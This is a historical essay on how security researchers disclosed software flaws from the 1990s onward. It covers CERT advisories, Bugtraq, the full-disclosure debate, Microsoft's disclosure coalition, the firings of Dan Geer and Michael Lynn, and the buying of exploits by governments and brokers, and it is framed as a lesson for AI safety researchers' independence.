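# How government and corporate money changed disclosure and independence in security research, and what this suggests for AI safety researchers

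## How hackers shared security flaws before there was a market for them

Vulnerability disclosure means making known the flaws that people find in software and hardware. In the early 1990s, many finders published flaws on open mailing lists, and nobody paid them for it. Over the following decades, software companies hired finders or paid them for private reports, governments and middlemen bought their discoveries, and some governments made rules about what finders must do with them. Each arrangement affected when flaws came to light, whether the research behind them was published, and who decided what researchers could say. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, now face the same issues, and many of them depend for money or access on the companies that build those systems.

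In 1993, Unix was a common operating system on university and company computers, and its users typed commands into a window provided by a program called xterm. Xterm could also save a log of the session to a file. On many machines it ran with the powers of "root", the administrator's account, which can change anything on the system. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer security body at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *xterm Logging Vulnerability* (1993) that an ordinary user could make xterm create or modify any file, and so gain root access.

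This was a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability. The vendor is the company or project that makes the flawed product. Here the vendors were the X Consortium, which maintained xterm, and the firms that shipped their own modified versions. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed, or an exploit for one. According to Medill on the Hill, a Northwestern University news site, the name refers to the "zero days" that the product's owners have had to stop the attack.

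Whoever found the xterm flaw had three options. Full disclosure means publishing all the details, with or without warning the vendor first. Coordinated disclosure, which people used to call "responsible disclosure", means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Non-disclosure means keeping the flaw secret, by choice or under a contract. Full and coordinated disclosure can look alike, because a finder may warn the vendor, wait a while and then publish everything. They differ in whether the vendor has any say over the publication date.

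### CERT and the vendor-first advisory

In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program by a Cornell graduate student, infected several thousand computers, according to the security company Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT was founded that year, and the handbook *Gray Hat Hacking* describes it as the response to the outbreak. The US Defense Department paid for it, as Menke (2000) noted in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. The government therefore funded the handling of flaws well before anyone sold them, though it paid for a clearing house and not for the flaws.

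The xterm advisory is typical of how the clearing house worked. CERT named the affected versions, stated the worst outcome, and told administrators how to check whether their copy had logging switched on. It then said they could install the vendor's patch, upgrade, or cut the logging feature out of the source code. The X Consortium's patch turned logging off, and CERT added that "a variation of the vulnerability" remained for anyone who turned it back on. CERT did not explain what the logging function did wrong or how an attacker would use it.

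That omission was deliberate, and it caused problems for the people CERT meant to protect. In *Xterm security hole* (16 November 1993), Dave Hayes wrote from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to ask whether anyone knew enough to say if the whole logging mechanism had to be removed. Some people at the laboratory used it, and Hayes could not tell exactly what the problem was from what CERT had published.

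Timing was the other complaint. Until October 2000 CERT did not publish flaws for which vendors had no patch, according to *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000). The xterm advisory only partly fit that rule, since the X Consortium had a patch but CERT was still "hopeful" that other vendors would follow. A vendor could in effect keep CERT quiet by never producing a fix, though the finder could still publish the flaw. Subscribers to Bugtraq, the mailing list Hayes had written to, joked about the delays. In May 1994, after a group that signed itself 8lgm posted an advisory about the Unix password program, one subscriber predicted that CERT would get round to the subject "sometime in 1995 - maybe". Gene Spafford (1994), writing from Purdue University, replied that this was unfair because CERT's job was to respond to break-ins. He thought the better question was how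 long Sun, the vendor, would take to issue an advisory and a patch. If Spafford was right about CERT's job, only the vendor had a duty to tell the public about a flaw that attackers were not yet using widely.

### Bugtraq

Hackers, who explored computer systems by breaking into them, traded techniques on dial-in bulletin boards through the 1980s, and some belonged to secret societies. Security professionals had closed mailing lists, including Zardoz, which started in 1989. Duo describes some Zardoz members only hinting at new bugs while others complained that the list was useless without full instructions.

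Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 as a mailing list that anybody could join. Its premise, as Jeremy Rauch put it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), was that security improves only when people understand the problems, so the details should no longer stay on closed lists of "so-called security experts". The welcome message for new subscribers (Bugtraq, 1995) promised detailed discussion of Unix holes, covering "what they are, how to exploit, and what to do to fix them", but ruled out "cracking systems". Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman stress in *From subversives to CEOs* that, unlike CERT, Bugtraq at first had no intermediary between the finder of a flaw and the readers, so nobody could make a precise report vague.

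In the first archived post, on 16 November, Peter Shipley used the number of CERT's xterm advisory as the subject line and explained how to exploit the flaw. Brian Bartholomew (1993), formerly of the University of Florida's mathematics department, replied within hours that this was "exactly the information I wanted to see without a bunch of legal noise".

The discussion that followed looks like administrators helping one another with a technical problem. Dave Goldberg (1993) of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, found that the exploit failed on machines running one vendor's older version, and suggested that the vendor might have fixed the flaw by accident. Shipley (1993) called this a "good guess" and reported a test on a different system at work. Patrick Allen, at a marine research institute in Monterey Bay, could create log files only where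 he already had permission to write, and asked whether he had missed something. The Bugtraq archive for that first week holds 34 messages, most of them about xterm or the advisory. With a working exploit, these administrators could check whether their own machines were at risk, which Hayes had not been able to do from CERT's text.

Bugtraq's openness brought clutter. In October 1994 Chasin (1994), in *From the Moderator*, warned the list's 2,000 members that he would have to start screening messages if they posted passwords, credit card numbers or copyrighted source code. He repeated the threat in February 1995. By May the list had 2,500 subscribers, and he had removed 43 of them in two days for abusing what he called a "healthy full disclosure security list". On 5 June 1995 Chasin (1995), in *Message from Moderator*, announced that Bugtraq was now moderated because of "the ridiculous amount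 of noise", and offered to lift moderation if the traffic improved.

The list's founder alone could now refuse a post, and vendors had no such power. His stated criterion was relevance. Goerzen and Coleman report that moderators later also blocked stolen card numbers and exploit code with hidden malicious functions. Other exploits were still welcome.

### The argument over full disclosure

The argument for publishing security flaws began with how vendors responded to reports of them. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman describe companies that dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that hackers were the only threat. Companies could not credibly say this once a working exploit was public. The L0pht, a group of hackers who shared a loft in Boston, took "making the theoretical practical" as a motto. In *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers* (1998), the Los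 Angeles Times reported that its members posted findings on the web, hoping to embarrass companies into fixing the flaws.

The most direct testimony that the threat of publication worked comes from Weld Pond, a member of the L0pht, in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* (2000). Pond had spoken with researchers who never intended to go public, and said vendors responded very differently to them than to the L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes for the L0pht in two weeks. This is one interested party's recollection, and the L0pht was famous enough to testify before the US Senate, so it might have had quick answers anyway. Still, the comparison is useful because the reports differed in whether vendors expected publication.

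Rauch also argued that keeping a flaw secret can leave only the defenders ignorant of it. The honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, he wrote, and exploits sometimes surfaced between the private report and the patch. An administrator who knows the details can test a network, switch off a feature or apply a stopgap before the official fix arrives. Rauch credited open discussion with teaching programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than that memory can hold. He said new exploits of this kind had fallen from ten a week to a trickle. That claim deserves caution because Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq by then, and because Weld Pond, an ally in the argument, listed buffer overruns a year later among the mistakes that developers kept repeating.

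Critics thought full disclosure mostly helped attackers. Marcus Ranum, who ran an intrusion-detection software company, told the Black Hat security conference in July 2000 that it was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning attackers who run tools that others wrote. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reports that Ranum compared the toolmakers to weapons dealers. Other critics pointed out that overworked administrators could not keep up with the published holes. Weld Pond conceded that most users did not patch promptly and that many never learned they needed to.

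Both camps accepted that publishing a flaw helped some attackers, so much depended on how many attackers already knew about it. The evidence on this was thin. Rauch cited a hole in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines open. He said attackers hit "relatively few" of them after the hole was published, but he gave no counts and admitted that nobody could easily tell which flaws were in use. Weld Pond argued that silence would replace many clumsy vandals with a few skilled intruders, who could find their own flaws or had "the connections to pay for them", and who could then work undetected for months. He may have been right, but neither side could observe what would happen if flaws were kept quiet.

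The critics' best evidence came later, from David Litchfield, who demonstrated an exploit for Microsoft's database server at Black Hat in 2002. According to Duo's history, he afterwards realised that the writers of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 users within minutes, might have used his code as a template. He came to doubt the value of publishing sample code. The episode is stronger evidence against releasing exploits than against describing flaws, a distinction close to the one CERT made. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT's vulnerability team, held that exploit code went beyond what anyone needed to secure a system, according to NewsFactor's *Full Disclosure*. Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator in 2000, disagreed. He told Lemos that an exploit was often the best explanation of a problem and that some vendors would not act without one.

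Some hackers opposed disclosure, as some vendors did, but for their own reasons. Around 2000, a loose "anti-security" movement held that only the underground should know about exploits, and some of its members broke into the computers of professionals who published them.

CERT itself moved closer to those who published flaws. Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that from 9 October CERT would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could shorten or lengthen the delay in special cases, such as active attacks. It would still withhold exploits, and would name reporters unless they preferred otherwise.

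### What finders earned, and what independence means

The promise to name reporters mattered because credit was the main thing a finder received. When CERT thanked five people in a January 1995 advisory about Unix mail software, a Bugtraq subscriber teased one of them about his "last billing" and complained that CERT should have pointed readers to 8lgm's earlier advisories. Karl Strickland (1995), another of the five, replied that CERT had at least given them early access to the new program, which his colleague had analysed version by version, writing fixes as he went. Nearly two years later, Aleph One (1996) replied to a subscriber who thought response teams came close to plagiarism when they reissued someone's fix without acknowledgement. Some hackers began using their real names so that the credit would go to someone a company could hire, and by the late 1990s companies were hiring them.

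Hackers had to seem safe to be hired, and the "hat" labels helped. In *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?*, Shaw (2000) recorded that a white hat told the vendor about a vulnerability, while a black hat exploited it for "nefarious ends". SecurityWeek reports that the L0pht coined "greyhat" in reaction to the idea of a pure white hat. People used the labels loosely. The Los Angeles Times described the L0pht as white hats in 1998, and Lemos called it a grey hat group two years later. Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022) that the colours expressed how willing a hacker was to work inside or outside the law, and that they were part of a public relations effort that turned suspects into employable experts. Their history draws on dozens of interviews as well as archives, so it probably leans towards the memories of those who made the change successfully. Adam Shostack, who was present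 for much of it, wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that they had captured it well.

A researcher's independence depends on three separate things: who pays them, who chooses their questions, and who can stop publication. Among the early Bugtraq posters, Shipley had tested the xterm flaw on machines at his employer, TRW, and Hayes and Goldberg wrote from institutional addresses. All three had employers, and some of those employers' money came from the government. But nothing in their messages suggests that an employer had assigned the xterm question or approved what they wrote, and Bugtraq's welcome message included the line "You own your own words." They drew salaries for other work and kept control of their questions and of publication. Someone who reported a flaw only to CERT gave up some of that control, because CERT waited for vendors and decided when to tell the public.

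In *The regimes of ethical hacking* (2025), the anthropologist David Bozzini divides the history of disclosure since the 1990s into three regimes. Under full disclosure, hackers published flaws to force companies to act. Coordinated disclosure then turned the contest into a collaboration with standards and policies. Bug bounty programmes, in which vendors pay outsiders who report flaws under the vendor's rules, made part of the work a market and the hackers something like gig workers. Why one regime gave way to another is disputed, and Bozzini does not think that companies simply bought the hackers off. The scheme is a good guide to the order of events, but it covers only disclosure, so it leaves out flaws that finders kept to themselves or sold to someone who wanted them kept secret.

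## How security jobs and vendor clients changed what hackers would publish

Many hackers got paid work in security before they could sell flaws on an open market. A hacker built a reputation by publicly attacking a vendor's products, then used it to get a job or a consulting contract, often at a security firm that had vendors as customers. The vendor, now a client, then had some influence over what the hacker published. Microsoft went through each of these steps with its critics.

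### From attacking Microsoft to working for it

By 1997, Microsoft's business operating system, Windows NT, was drawing so many complaints on Bugtraq that security consultant Russ Cooper started a separate list, NTBugtraq. That March, Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator rights copy NT's scrambled passwords into a file. Goerzen and Coleman recount that Microsoft was then selling NT as a safer alternative to Unix. Microsoft responded that the problem was "not a security flaw" and that customers should protect their administrator accounts.

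At the Black Hat conference that summer, a hacker known as Hobbit was going through weaknesses in Microsoft's products when Paul Leach, the company's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to dispute a point about encryption. Before DEF CON, the hacker convention that followed, Microsoft employees quietly had dinner in Las Vegas with Hobbit, Yobie Benjamin and Peiter Zatko, the L0pht member known as Mudge. Benjamin called the dinner a "good first effort", but Zatko said he had been about to walk out after seven minutes. In July Microsoft's head of NT marketing told a trade newspaper that "the hackers do a service". These overtures did not restrain the L0pht, which a couple of weeks later sent several mailing lists a long written attack on NT, along with a new version of its password-cracking program.

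In January 2000 the L0pht became part of @stake, a new security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Microsoft was one of its clients, and @stake examined some of the company's software designs for security problems, according to Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's "highest priority", and the company began hiring from the same circle of hackers. Window Snyder, formerly of @stake, started BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers to Microsoft. A L0pht member described the policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with eventually getting Microsoft to act. The campaign probably helped, but Gates also had other reasons, since the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's software only months earlier.

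Publishing a flaw also advertised the security firm that found it. Shepherd (2003) observed in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* that press coverage could bring a firm substantial revenue from new or larger contracts. A firm like @stake could therefore face a conflict of interest, because its findings attracted customers and some of its customers made the flawed products.

### Putting the vendor-first rule in writing

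In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, set out what the company wanted from researchers. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step exploit instructions without regard to how people might use them. He pointed to five recent worms that attacked flaws for which such instructions were already public, and some of the worms reused the published code and file names. He wrote that administrators did not need this detail to protect their systems, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He also argued that exploits had not frightened people into patching, since vendors had released fixes as much as a year before the worms struck and few users had applied them.

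The copied code is good evidence that publication made these worms easier to write. It is less clear whether silence would have prevented them, because the patches were also public, and an attacker can work out the flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch.

Microsoft was itself a customer of security consultants. Culp ended by suggesting that customers thinking of hiring a consultant ask for the consultant's policy on information anarchy and make "an informed buying decision".

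On 8 November 2001 Microsoft announced a coalition with five security firms: BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, Internet Security Systems (ISS) and @stake. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) called it a coalition against full disclosure. Members would withhold details of new flaws during a 30-day grace period, according to *Cracking Down on Hackers* (Fisher, 2001). The slides for the announcement, *Toward the development of industry standards for security vulnerability handling*, included a plan to form an organisation to continue the work.

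Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy, who ran a small security firm outside the coalition, wrote in *It's Time to be Responsible* (2002) that member firms paid an annual fee, received licences and source code worth far more, and in return reported Microsoft's flaws only to Microsoft. They did not quote the agreement, and their picture of a "black hole" is hard to reconcile with a 30-day limit. They gave a more concrete example of delay, writing that Microsoft kept a flaw in Windows XP secret for almost two months, although users could have protected themselves in the meantime with a personal firewall.

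Chris Wysopal of @stake became a public face of the plan. A year earlier, as Weld Pond of the L0pht, he had argued that Microsoft quickly fixed the flaws the group reported because it expected the group to publish them. The hacker site Attrition, in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, complained that he had become "somewhat of a spokesperson" for Microsoft's initiative. It added that he had contributed to RFPolicy, an earlier disclosure policy by the hacker Rain Forest Puppy. But RFPolicy also told finders to contact the vendor first, so Wysopal had accepted that principle before the coalition existed. His new position may have changed which rules he promoted more than what he believed.

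In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of MITRE proposed a full standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) would have required a vendor to acknowledge a report within seven days and said it should try to fix the flaw within 30. A vendor that missed the 30-day target had to give specific reasons, and the finder should allow extra time if the vendor was acting in good faith. The vendor could also ask for a grace period of up to 30 days for customers to install the fix before the finder released details useful to attackers. If the vendor ran out of time, the finder should work with a coordinator to announce the flaw.

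CERT's 45-day rule of 2000 set a default disclosure date that did not depend on a patch. The draft made 30 days a target and stated no limit on extensions for a vendor that was trying to fix the flaw. Finders could still publish eventually, but the date now depended largely on the vendor's progress. The vendor had to credit finders who followed the process but could choose whether to credit those who did not. Credit mattered to finders because, according to the draft, vendors seldom paid them.

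Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft because the IETF deals with technical protocols, not human conduct. The IETF's record shows that they posted it on 15 February 2002 and that it expired on 10 October. The Organization for Internet Safety, the body the coalition had promised, took over the work. It opened its own draft for comment from 4 June to 7 July 2003 and released version 1.0 by the end of July (Organization for Internet Safety, 2003). The document built on the Christey–Wysopal text and asked researchers to keep quiet voluntarily, as Fisher (2003) reported in *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan*. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Jason Coombs objected that some security vendors and researchers earned income from such a process, and that their interests did not outweigh everybody else's.

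The rules had no legal force. Firms followed them because they had signed up, or because customers might take Culp's advice and hire someone else.

### Dan Geer's report on Microsoft

Disclosure rules covered individual flaws. Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, lost his job over a broader criticism.

On 24 September 2003 Geer and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that the dominance of Windows had created a "monoculture" in which the same viruses and attacks could hit nearly every computer, and that organisations should buy software from other vendors as well. They released the paper through the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals. Fisher (2003) reports in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* that, on a call with reporters, Geer identified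 himself as an @stake employee and said the opinions were his own.

The next day @stake announced that Geer had stopped working there on 23 September, the day before publication. Its statement, printed in E-Commerce Times, called his part in the report "not sanctioned" and said the report's values were out of line with the company's. But a person familiar with the matter told Bridis that executives had fired Geer by telephone on the morning of the announcement. James Mobley, @stake's chief executive, told Verton (2003), in *Sidebar*, that Geer had not returned several calls, and that when he finally called back, after the report came out, Mobley told him @stake no longer needed him. Either the company had already decided to dismiss him before the report appeared, or it backdated the dismissal.

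The company's explanations varied. Wysopal, by then its director of research and development, did not dispute that diverse systems are safer, but he found the report one-sided. He also told Bridis that Geer had presented his own views as the company's consensus, which does not match Fisher's account of the call. An anonymous @stake official was blunter, telling Computerworld that Geer, as a corporate officer, should have known that Microsoft was a client, and that the issue was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients". Stormwalker (2003) copied these comments to the Full Disclosure list in *More on Dan Geer*.

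Microsoft and @stake both denied that Microsoft had any part in the decision to dismiss Geer. Geer told Fisher that nobody could ever prove it did, and suggested that "a phone call wasn't needed". Bruce Schneier, a co-author, said much the same in *Firing Spurs Unease* (Fisher, 2003). Their theory is almost impossible to disprove because it predicts no evidence of contact. But if the anonymous official was right, the firm dismissed Geer to protect its relationship with a client, whether or not the client asked it to.

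There is a reasonable case for @stake, since most companies would object if a senior executive joined a client's rivals in publicly attacking that client. Bridis reported that the CCIA had funded the report. Geer denied this in *Geer Says He Knew What Was @Stake*, saying that the group had neither sponsored the work nor paid him and that he had approached it for publicity. Verton, who covered the story for Computerworld, thought the report was valuable but that its authors had undermined their claim to independence by allying themselves with the CCIA. Yet Geer had made similar arguments in speeches and papers throughout his time at @stake, and said that colleagues used to congratulate him on them. This attack seems to have differed in its prominence and in the company it named.

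In the Bugtraq post *@Stake pulls pin on Geer*, Kobly (2003) contrasted Geer's dismissal with @Stake's stated creed that "we must not be afraid to take things apart". By the end of December, Geer had another job and was as outspoken as before, according to *Oh Dan Geer, where art thou?*. But he was well known and had some 30 years of experience, and a junior consultant in his place might have had a harder time.

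Some people declined to sign the report. Geer told Fisher that he had asked nine academics to join, and all had said it was "too hot for their position". He added that they had tenure but still needed funding. Schneier told Bridis that other experts supported the report but could not take part publicly. Both accounts come from the report's own side, and the evidence is not entirely consistent. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University had discussed the project with Geer and was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft at the time. He said he had declined for other reasons, though he was appalled by Geer's dismissal. Even so, the refusals suggest that funders influenced people who had no contract with Microsoft and whose silence would normally have gone unnoticed.

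### Michael Lynn's talk on Cisco

Unlike Geer, who chose his own subject, Michael Lynn worked on one assigned by his employer, ISS, a member of Microsoft's 2001 coalition. In January 2005 Cisco, the dominant maker of internet routers, announced a flaw in IOS, their operating system. ISS wanted to protect its own customers, but Cisco would not share the details, so managers asked Lynn to take IOS apart and find the flaw. Lynn told Zetter (2005), in *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*, that he found a more serious problem, which let an attacker control a router rather than just crash it. Cisco replied that nobody could run an attacker's code on IOS, and Lynn's annoyed managers told him to prove otherwise.

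ISS submitted Lynn's results to Black Hat as a talk. On 14 June Cisco staff visited ISS in Atlanta, where Lynn demonstrated the attack to an impressed engineer. According to Jeff Moss, who ran the conference, ISS's marketing reviewers approved the presentation three times. Moss (2005), in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, added that Lynn disclosed no new vulnerability, since Cisco already knew of the flaw he used and had fixed it. Lynn was the first to prove that attackers could use this type of bug to take over Cisco routers reliably.

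About two weeks before the conference, ISS began to change its mind. Managers first told Lynn that Cisco might join him on stage. Then they said they would fire him unless he removed all mention of reverse engineering or cancelled the talk. Cisco wanted him to wait a year, until it had released a new version of IOS. Lynn thought the talk should come before the release, because the new version would make it possible for a worm to spread from router to router. Chris Rouland, ISS's chief technology officer, said the talk simply "wasn't ready yet". Lynn asked whether Cisco was threatening ISS, and managers said no. He suspected the two companies were exchanging favours, but he had no direct evidence.

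Cisco had workers tear 20 pages out of the conference book and ordered 2,000 CDs destroyed (Schneier, 2005, *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*). Lynn resigned on 27 July. He went on stage to give a substitute talk on internet telephony, asked who wanted to hear about Cisco, and gave his original talk instead. He ended by pointing the audience to his résumé and asking for a job.

Cisco and ISS went to court, arguing that the information was a trade secret and that Lynn had obtained it illegally by reverse engineering, according to Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*. The parties settled a day after the talk. *Cisco, ISS, Michael Lynn and Black Hat sign legal accord* (Messmer, 2005) reported that Lynn accepted a permanent injunction that required him to return the disassembled code and never discuss the presentation again. Black Hat had to hand over any video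 of the talk.

Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) presents the lawsuit as "a last resort" against the release of proprietary information. Cisco said it objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. Cisco and ISS had prepared a substitute talk that covered the flaw without Cisco's code, but the conference would not let them give it. The objection to publishing code is serious, for the reasons Culp gave. The charge of illegality is harder to accept, because ISS had ordered the reverse engineering. Moss pointed out that Cisco never made the same claim against ISS, its fellow plaintiff.

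The talk affected when customers learned about the problem. Cisco promised a security advisory within a day of its statement, to clear up what it called confusion caused by Lynn. Moss, whose conference was a defendant in the case, wrote that owners had since patched thousands of routers. He gave no source for the number, but his account fits Lynn's complaint that nobody patched routers because nobody believed an attacker could take them over. The lawsuit may also have discouraged private reports. Marc Maiffret of eEye Digital Security, a rival research firm, asked Messmer why anyone would report a flaw to Cisco if this was the response.

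ISS paid Lynn, chose his research question and approved his talk, then withdrew approval when its interests changed. He had to give up his salary to speak, and could then do so only once. Geer's employer acted against him after he published. Both cases became public because the researchers went ahead, and nobody can count the talks that employees quietly dropped at a manager's request.

### The anti-security objection

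Hackers in the anti-security movement rejected the bargain altogether and wanted to keep exploits within the underground. They argued that publication served the security industry, because security firms published flaws and exploits, unskilled attackers used them, and frightened companies then bought scanners, firewalls and audits from the same firms.

Part of this charge was accurate. Shepherd reported that ISS, after criticism of how it handled several flaws in 2002, adopted a policy of telling its paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the vendor. Under the policy, ISS might also build tests for the flaw into its products, while the general public had to wait. Lynn's account is more damaging. Before the dispute over his talk, he said, ISS managers wanted to give his working exploit to every sales engineer and penetration tester (staff who test customers' defences by attacking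 them), as he understood it to hurt Cisco. When he warned that the code would leak, a colleague answered, "That's Cisco's problem." Lynn resigned immediately, and ISS kept him only by letting him decide who could see the exploit. This is one side of a bitter quarrel, but if it is true, ISS's commercial interests pushed first towards reckless sharing and then towards silence.

Professionals had already replied to a similar attack from within their own industry. In *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, McClure and Scambray (2000) answered a faction that wanted to make publishing such material illegal. Like Rauch a year earlier, they argued that secrecy would leave only the defenders ignorant. They wrote that showing a manager his own cracked password won more money for security than telling him he was at risk. When critics complained that break-ins had risen alongside disclosure,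 they replied that the internet had grown even faster. They admitted that people sometimes abused disclosure for "corporate marketing" but considered this a minor problem. They also had an interest in the debate, since McClure was a co-founder of Foundstone, which joined Microsoft's coalition against full disclosure 15 months later.

The underground had its own interest in secrecy. Morgenstern and Parker (2002), in *The Realities of Disclosure*, described black hats as prizing secret information and trying to write an exploit before a flaw became public, so that they could keep using it undetected. Secrecy also preserved a flaw's value to anyone willing to pay for it. Anti-security hackers were right that security firms profited from publication, but that does not mean users would have been safer without it, since a flaw known only to intruders stays unfixed.

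## Government contracts and the sale of exploits

Governments were among those willing to pay for a secret flaw. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police use exploits to get into the phones and computers of people they want to watch. They need the vendor not to know about the flaw, because a fix makes the exploit useless on every machine that receives it. A government that buys an exploit is therefore paying for silence from the start, whereas ISS hired Michael Lynn to do research and only later tried to silence him.

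### Why disclosure wipes out the price

Charlie Miller worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years before he tried to sell an exploit himself. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) explains why exploits were hard to sell. A flaw is worth money only while few people know about it, so its price can fall from very high to almost nothing in an instant. Publication or a patch would cause this, and so might an unrelated change, such as the vendor rebuilding the program with a new protection switched on. Sellers could rarely predict these events, so they had to assume that an exploit might lose its value any day.

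An exploit could lose its value before a sale closed. Adriel Desautels, whose firm SNOSoft brokered exploits, told Miller that selling to the better-paying buyers usually took one or two months and sometimes more than four.

Sellers also had trouble showing buyers a flaw without giving it away. Miller gave the example of a flaw in WU-FTPD, a file-transfer server. Saying that it worked without a password and overflowed a certain area of memory would have told the buyer where to look, because little of the program's code runs before the password check. Even a list of affected versions could be enough, since the buyer could compare the first vulnerable version with the one before it. Miller suggested that the two sides meet in person. The buyer would bring discs and install the target software on the seller's machine, and the seller would break into it over a direct cable and then take the machine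 home. Miller admitted that this was slow and expensive.

Buyers paid the most when sellers gave up all rights to an exploit, but the sellers still knew how it worked, so buyers had to rely on a promise not to share it. A contract could require the seller to return the money if the flaw became public, but the buyer would struggle to prove that the seller had passed it on under another name. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, said of the results, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

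If a buyer took the details and did not pay, the seller's only threat was to publish them, which would destroy their value to both sides. The L0pht had used full disclosure to make vendors fix flaws, while an exploit seller would use it to make a customer pay.

### Miller's two attempts

In June 2005 Miller found a flaw in a common Linux background program that an attacker could exploit over a network. As a former NSA employee, he submitted it on 7 November to the agency's prepublication review, which checks what its staff and former staff want to release. A legal dispute followed over whether the vulnerability was classified, and the NSA approved release on 27 July 2006, more than eight months later. The agency could hold back the research even though it no longer employed Miller and had not asked for the work.

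Miller offered the exploit to the government the same day. Transversal Technologies, a friend's company with more official contacts, took it to several agencies for a 10% cut. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so fast that he decided he had asked for too little. The deal was conditional on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do.

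On 11 August Miller gave the buyer the exploit so that the buyer could try to adapt it. Two weeks later the buyer was still testing it, and Miller had not been paid and could not take the information back. On 25 August Miller sent the Full Disclosure mailing list a bogus message asking for the contact details of a researcher named "Gobbles". Under the signature was a hash, a short string calculated from the exploit file. The hash did not reveal the exploit, but anyone who later had the file could repeat the calculation and get the same string. Miller could therefore prove that he had held the exploit on that date, but the hash would not have stopped the buyer from using the exploit without paying.

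Three days later the two sides agreed on $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on the version in question, and Miller had a cheque by 8 September. He thought he might have misjudged the fair price by a factor of ten or more. He credited the sale to personal contacts, who found the buyer and gave the buyer some confidence that he would not sell the exploit again. Fifteen months had passed since the discovery, and his account mentions no report to the program's maintainers.

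Miller's second attempt at a sale failed. An acquaintance asked him for help selling a vulnerability in Microsoft PowerPoint, discovered on 20 January 2007. Miller approached the government on 25 January, finished a working exploit on 28 January and turned to security companies on 10 February. He guessed it might sell for $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. Offers started at $5,000, and he agreed to $12,000 from a foreign firm. Then he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after its discovery. Miller had been ready to send the firm the exploit before being paid.

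To show how little sellers knew, Miller collected the prices he could find. They came from conversations, press reports and one interrupted auction.

| What was for sale | Estimated price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Some exploits" | $200,000–250,000 | A government official, on what "some people" pay |
| A significant, reliable exploit | $125,000 | Adriel Desautels of SNOSoft |
| Internet Explorer exploit | $60,000–120,000 | H.D. Moore, security researcher |
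| Exploit for Windows Vista | $50,000 | Raimund Genes of Trend Micro |
| Exploit ready for use in an attack | $20,000–30,000 | David Maynor of SecureWorks |
| Purchases by the Zero Day Initiative and iDefense | $2,000–10,000 | Maynor again |
| Exploit for Windows image files | $4,000 | Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky |
| Microsoft Excel vulnerability | At least $1,200 | Bidding on eBay, before the site removed it |
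| Mozilla vulnerability | $500 | Mozilla's bug bounty |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest. Some prices were for exclusive rights and others were not, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the low prices mostly came from buyers such as Mozilla and the Zero Day Initiative, which wanted the flaws fixed. Buyers who wanted to use an exploit could pay far more, and a researcher who preferred disclosure gave up the extra money.

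### From researcher to agency today

Governments now buy many exploits from private firms. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) notes that Google attributed about half of the zero-days it found attackers using in 2023 and 2024 to companies that sell to governments. The figure covers only detected attacks.

Her study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is one of the fullest accounts of how US agencies acquire exploits. She interviewed about 30 people between December 2024 and March 2025, including founders of exploit firms, officials who buy from them and former intelligence officers. Most spoke anonymously. She disclosed that she had worked in the field and founded a hacking conference in Washington, that many of her sources were colleagues, and that one was her husband, who ran a programme at the Pentagon's research agency that appears in the study. She recommends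 larger budgets for buying exploits. Her sources have first-hand knowledge of the trade, but few had reason to argue that it should be smaller.

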